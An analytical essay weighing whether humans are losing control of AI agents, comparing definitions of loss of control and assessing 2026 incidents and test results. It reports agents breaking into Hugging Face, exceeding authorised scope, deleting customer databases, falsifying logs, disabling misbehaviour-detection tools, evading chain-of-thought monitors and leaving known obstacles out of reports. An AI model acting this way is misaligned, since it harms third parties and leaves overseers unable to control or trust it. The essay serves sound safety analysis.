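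The first three support a claim about the present, and the fourth extends it to the future. A *released* system is one that customers can use, whether its developer or a host runs it.

### Three definitions of loss of control

Every accident from Replit's deleted database to the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control in the everyday sense, but formal definitions require more. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own.

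The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more strictly. It uses the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so he helped produce both definitions.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, falls between the two. It describes a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results.

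These definitions give different answers when an operator can stop a system but doesn't know it needs to. OpenAI could have ended its test runs at any time in July, but it didn't know about the attack until 19 July. This counts as a loss of control under the UN definition, because an operator can't reliably stop something it hasn't noticed. IST's definition depends only on whether the operator was able to act, so under it OpenAI had not lost control.

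| Case | UN panel | IST | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (internal test) | Yes, until OpenAI contained the agents | Only if an ability that nobody knows to use doesn't count | No, because OpenAI regained control |
| AISI's agents targeting real people (test) | Partly, because nobody was watching the runs live | No, because AISI stopped the runs and most of the effects were reversible | No, because AISI regained control |
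| PocketOS deletion (customer use) | Only if losing one of the three abilities is enough | No, because Railway restored the data | No, because the customer could still switch the agent off |

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the agents' first unsanctioned action, so the institute could not reliably have stopped them before then. But it is unclear whether AISI had lost the ability to direct the agents, because it had given them little direction. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not cover how they could use the internet.

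Some definitions are far looser than any of these. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2025 US Senate bill that defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this would cover a chatbot that answers in French when its user asked for English.

Bengio also distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which the system undermines human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The Hugging Face attack involved both. The agents got past OpenAI's network controls, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the package server in June but let the run continue. Better training might prevent active loss of control, but it can't ensure that people oversee the system.

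IST's framework, which predates these incidents, has warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 4 lists widespread incidents in production, three or more danger signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face attack showed at least three danger signs: deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources and coordination between AI systems to get around human control. Some agents also tried to falsify their logs, and Hugging Face suffered real harm. But OpenAI was running a test, so the attack was not a production incident in the usual sense. If level 4 requires every item on its list, the attack does not reach that level.

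Russell's statement is therefore true by the UN panel's definition and false by the *International AI Safety Report*'s, so people can disagree about it while agreeing on what happened in July.

### From tests to released models

Between 21 July and 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed incidents from hacking tests. An article for company lawyers on Mondaq says that, according to public accounts, none happened in ordinary commercial use. The tests had reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model involved in AISI's incident was on sale in the configuration AISI tested.

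OpenAI goes further in its August report, which claims that its customer safeguards would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. It says its filters for hacking requests would have flagged the agents' work on the test. In its preliminary experiments, the harness and system prompt from its products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also tested some of the July transcripts with *auto-review*, in which a second model checks commands that need elevated permissions. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

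The filters' result was almost inevitable, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack and a filter for hacking requests should catch that. Most customers' tasks contain no such request. The OpenAI agent that probed the package server on 8 May, for example, was trying to complete a spreadsheet, so a filter could have caught it only after it began to plan or write the attack.

Auto-review is more relevant because it examines what an agent does, whatever the task. The attack took thousands of steps, so flagging most of the dangerous actions would have been more than enough to alert somebody. But OpenAI only recommends auto-review to customers, so some presumably work without it. Auto-review either blocks a flagged command or asks the user, who may approve it. OpenAI also ran this check when it already knew what the agents had done, and recognising a new kind of attack is harder.

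The hundredfold reduction would be impressive if outsiders confirmed it, but customers can't work out from it how many attacks to expect. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of runs without safeguards led to an attack. The safeguards would reduce this to 0.02%, and a million customer runs would still produce 200 attacks. The real rate is probably far lower in ordinary work, which gives an agent much less reason to attack anyone. But customers run agents far more often than testers do, so even a very low rate could produce many incidents.

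OpenAI's own experience is the best evidence that these problems also occur outside tests. On 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during use by staff, in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Before restoring limited access, it also improved the model's training, added monitoring that follows a whole run, and gave users more control.

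In this case, ordinary work revealed failures that the tests had missed, even though people often assume that tests are harsher than real use. The customers' accidents at Replit and PocketOS also happened outside any test. Released models clearly can act against their instructions. There is much less evidence that they will break into other companies as the July agents did, because in both accidents the agent used access it already had or could easily find.

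### Customers' platforms and test environments

Customers' agents can be more restricted than agents in a test environment. They normally run with the developer's filters on, and OpenAI's products give them far smaller reasoning budgets than some of its July agents had. But many customers' agents have internet access and live credentials because their work requires them, whereas OpenAI and Irregular had at least intended to keep their agents offline.

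Willison was surprised that AISI had run its agents without any network sandbox. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets, given that the filters were also off. Many customers also run agents with an open connection, but rely on the filters for protection.

Customers may also be able to see less of what their agents do than OpenAI could, since OpenAI had kept most of the records it needed to reconstruct the July attack. The Mondaq article advises companies to choose one important task that an agent performs and check whether they could tell from records alone what instructions it had, which credentials it used and whom it contacted. It also advises them to check which of these records would still exist 90 days later. A company that can't establish these things has less visibility than OpenAI had, even if its agents have never caused trouble.

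Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, who is joining Berkeley, doubt that humans are losing control of AI. But they concede, according to The Indian Express, that companies have implemented basic controls less well than the two had expected. If large AI developers neglected such controls, smaller companies with fewer security staff probably haven't done better on average.

Some industries are more careful. In June the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance that would require banks and other regulated firms to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model. The test environments have also changed since July. OpenAI has restricted its research network, and on 1 October AISI published an update on its own security changes. Customers' platforms may therefore compare less favourably with the test environments now than they did in the summer.

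The third premise is plausible for network access and credentials but wrong for the filters around the model. Settling it would require a survey of how customers set up their agents.

### Capability against control

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel also concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In September it added that safeguards were advancing more slowly than capabilities.

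This comparison is difficult because control has no measure equivalent to task length, so nobody can calculate a doubling time for it. The nearest substitute is to give successive models the same test and see whether later ones break more rules.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. The targets were simulated and out of scope, nobody had asked for an attack, and OpenAI's hacking filters were off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

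OpenAI reports the opposite trend. Its safety overview for Astra says the model is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that made Astra look worse. OpenAI included some of these findings in the longer *system card*, the safety document that accompanies a model. In these, Astra created fake identities during simulated attacks on open-source maintainers.

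Both results can be correct, because the tests were different. A model that respects a clearly stated target may still attack someone when the limits are less clear. AISI's figure also counts only completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as the tendency to attack, and Sol may have tried as often as Astra but failed more. Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs, so it must have tried in at least that many. OpenAI's 0% therefore can't describe how the model behaves in general. Even within one test, a model that goes out of scope in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of staying in scope for 100 runs.

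OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, though the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who quotes the card at length in his newsletter thezvi, thinks this makes test results increasingly misleading, so that similar scores mean developers' control is weakening. He may be right, but the scores can't confirm it, because a model that behaves well only in tests would get the same scores as one that always behaves well.

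The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading *chain-of-thought monitoring* in some tests. OpenAI introduced this monitoring of agents' written reasoning after the Hugging Face attack, and it will become less effective if later models can reason without alerting the monitor. In Mowshowitz's reading, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

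In October, according to the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt, agents doing internal programming work at OpenAI switched off or disrupted tools meant to detect misbehaviour, and the company admitted that it had no convincing explanation. OpenAI was still trying to find out whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to avoid oversight. Only a tendency to avoid oversight would suggest that more capable models will work against the people monitoring them, but overeagerness would still be a serious fault because it would also have disabled or disrupted the monitoring.

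This evidence gives the fourth premise some support but does not establish it. One model did worse than its predecessor on one of AISI's tests but, by OpenAI's account, better on OpenAI's own tests. Controls have also improved, partly because the incidents exposed how poor they were. A developer that had neglected basic security can make rapid progress for a while by catching up.

### Early losses, a warning shot or ordinary faults

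Russell sees the incidents as early examples of a larger problem. He asks how people can keep power "over entities far more powerful than ourselves", and he expects similar events outside computer security, for example in financial markets. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, shares this worry. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and says Anthropic is not clearly on track to solve alignment for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both are mainly concerned with systems that don't exist yet. The July attack makes their forecast more credible because the agents knowingly crossed a limit, but it doesn't show what a superintelligent system would do.

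OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and "for the world". This is compatible with its claim that customers' safeguards would have caught the agents, if the warning is about future models and the claim is about current ones. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous and hard to control when a harm is spectacular, but as a tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. In her view, both descriptions move responsibility away from the company. Her criticism is a good reason to check OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't show that either of OpenAI's statements is false.

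Many security practitioners see the incidents as ordinary engineering faults. Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at the company Secure, told SecurityBrief UK that "the strongest response is still standard cyber hygiene done well". That view fits AISI's open connection and Irregular's misconfigured one, but it fits the Hugging Face attack less well. OpenAI had a barrier, and its agents got through by finding flaws in Artifactory that the software's maker didn't know about. Good practice includes having a second barrier in case the first fails, so OpenAI still made an engineering mistake. But a company now needs barriers that can withstand a skilled attacker inside its own test environment, which few companies needed before.

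The UN panel accepts part of this view. Its "default interpretation" of the attack is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It also raises a possibility it considers more serious, that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the agents were still trying to complete the tasks they had been given, that people could intervene, and that there is little evidence that the agents had persistent goals of their own. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge University, similarly objects to words such as "scheming" and "rogue" because they can imply an intention that the behaviour doesn't establish.

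The records from July support Narayanan and Kapoor on the main point. Most of the agents were trying to get a better score on their assigned test, even when they broke rules to do it. An earlier case involving ROME, an agent model linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, is a better candidate for a goal unrelated to the task. In December 2025, researchers noted that ROME agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside servers. But a few attempts are not evidence that a goal persists from one task to the next.

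But an agent doesn't need goals of its own to be hard to control. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in whether the agents were pursuing a good score or some other goal. Goals matter more for future risk. An agent that breaks rules only when it is stuck should become safer if its operator gives it tasks it can complete and a way to quit, but one with a lasting aim that conflicts with its operator's would look for other opportunities to pursue that aim.

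### What missing numbers do to each argument

Each of these positions relies on incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. The number of incidents can't show whether control is getting worse unless the number of agent runs is also known. If developers ran agents ten times as often as a year earlier and reported three times as many incidents, reported incidents per run would have fallen by 70%. Even a rapid rise in the daily counts from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience therefore can't support Russell's view on its own.

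Those who find the incidents reassuring have the same problem. Only one of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit happened in customer use, but this may reflect where people looked. A developer can read the transcripts of its own tests, while privacy rules and hosts such as AWS limit how much of customers' work it can see. Customers tend to notice when an agent deletes their database, but they may not notice if it breaks into somebody else's, and the victim may not either, as in two of Anthropic's cases.

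Selective disclosure also distorts the case for better engineering. Attempts that a barrier stopped mostly go unreported, so the published incidents don't show how often good barriers stop a determined agent, which a company needs to know before relying on them. Readers who see only these incidents can easily conclude, without enough evidence, that better barriers would have prevented them all.

Developers could supply much of the missing information by reporting how many runs they examined, in tests and in customer use, and how many out-of-scope attempts their safeguards blocked. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction would be far more informative if the company also published the two rates it compared and the number of runs behind each.

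### The premise that carries the disagreement

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. People can settle the first by agreeing on a definition, and better records would resolve most of the uncertainty about the second and third. Russell, Narayanan and Kapoor could agree on everything that happened in 2026 and still disagree about whether well-built controls will hold as models become more capable.

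The incidents are poor evidence on that question because so many of the controls were badly built. An agent's escape through an open connection reveals little about whether it could get through a closed one. According to The Indian Express, Narayanan and Kapoor think the case for slowing AI development would become much stronger if increasingly capable systems began to defeat serious attempts to control them. OpenAI may already have seen a limited example. When it tested its rebuilt research environments in September, its agents escaped again through previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI had told those agents to attack, so the test measured their ability to escape rather than their tendency to try it unprompted.

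In September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway called for a legal ban on selling models that fail safety and control benchmarks. A benchmark that could settle the fourth premise would test each new model with every safeguard on, include both ordinary work and tasks the model could not finish, and record blocked as well as successful attempts to get past the safeguards. Russell's case would be much stronger if successive models got through the same well-built controls increasingly often, while the sceptics would have the better argument if the rate stayed flat as the models became more capable.
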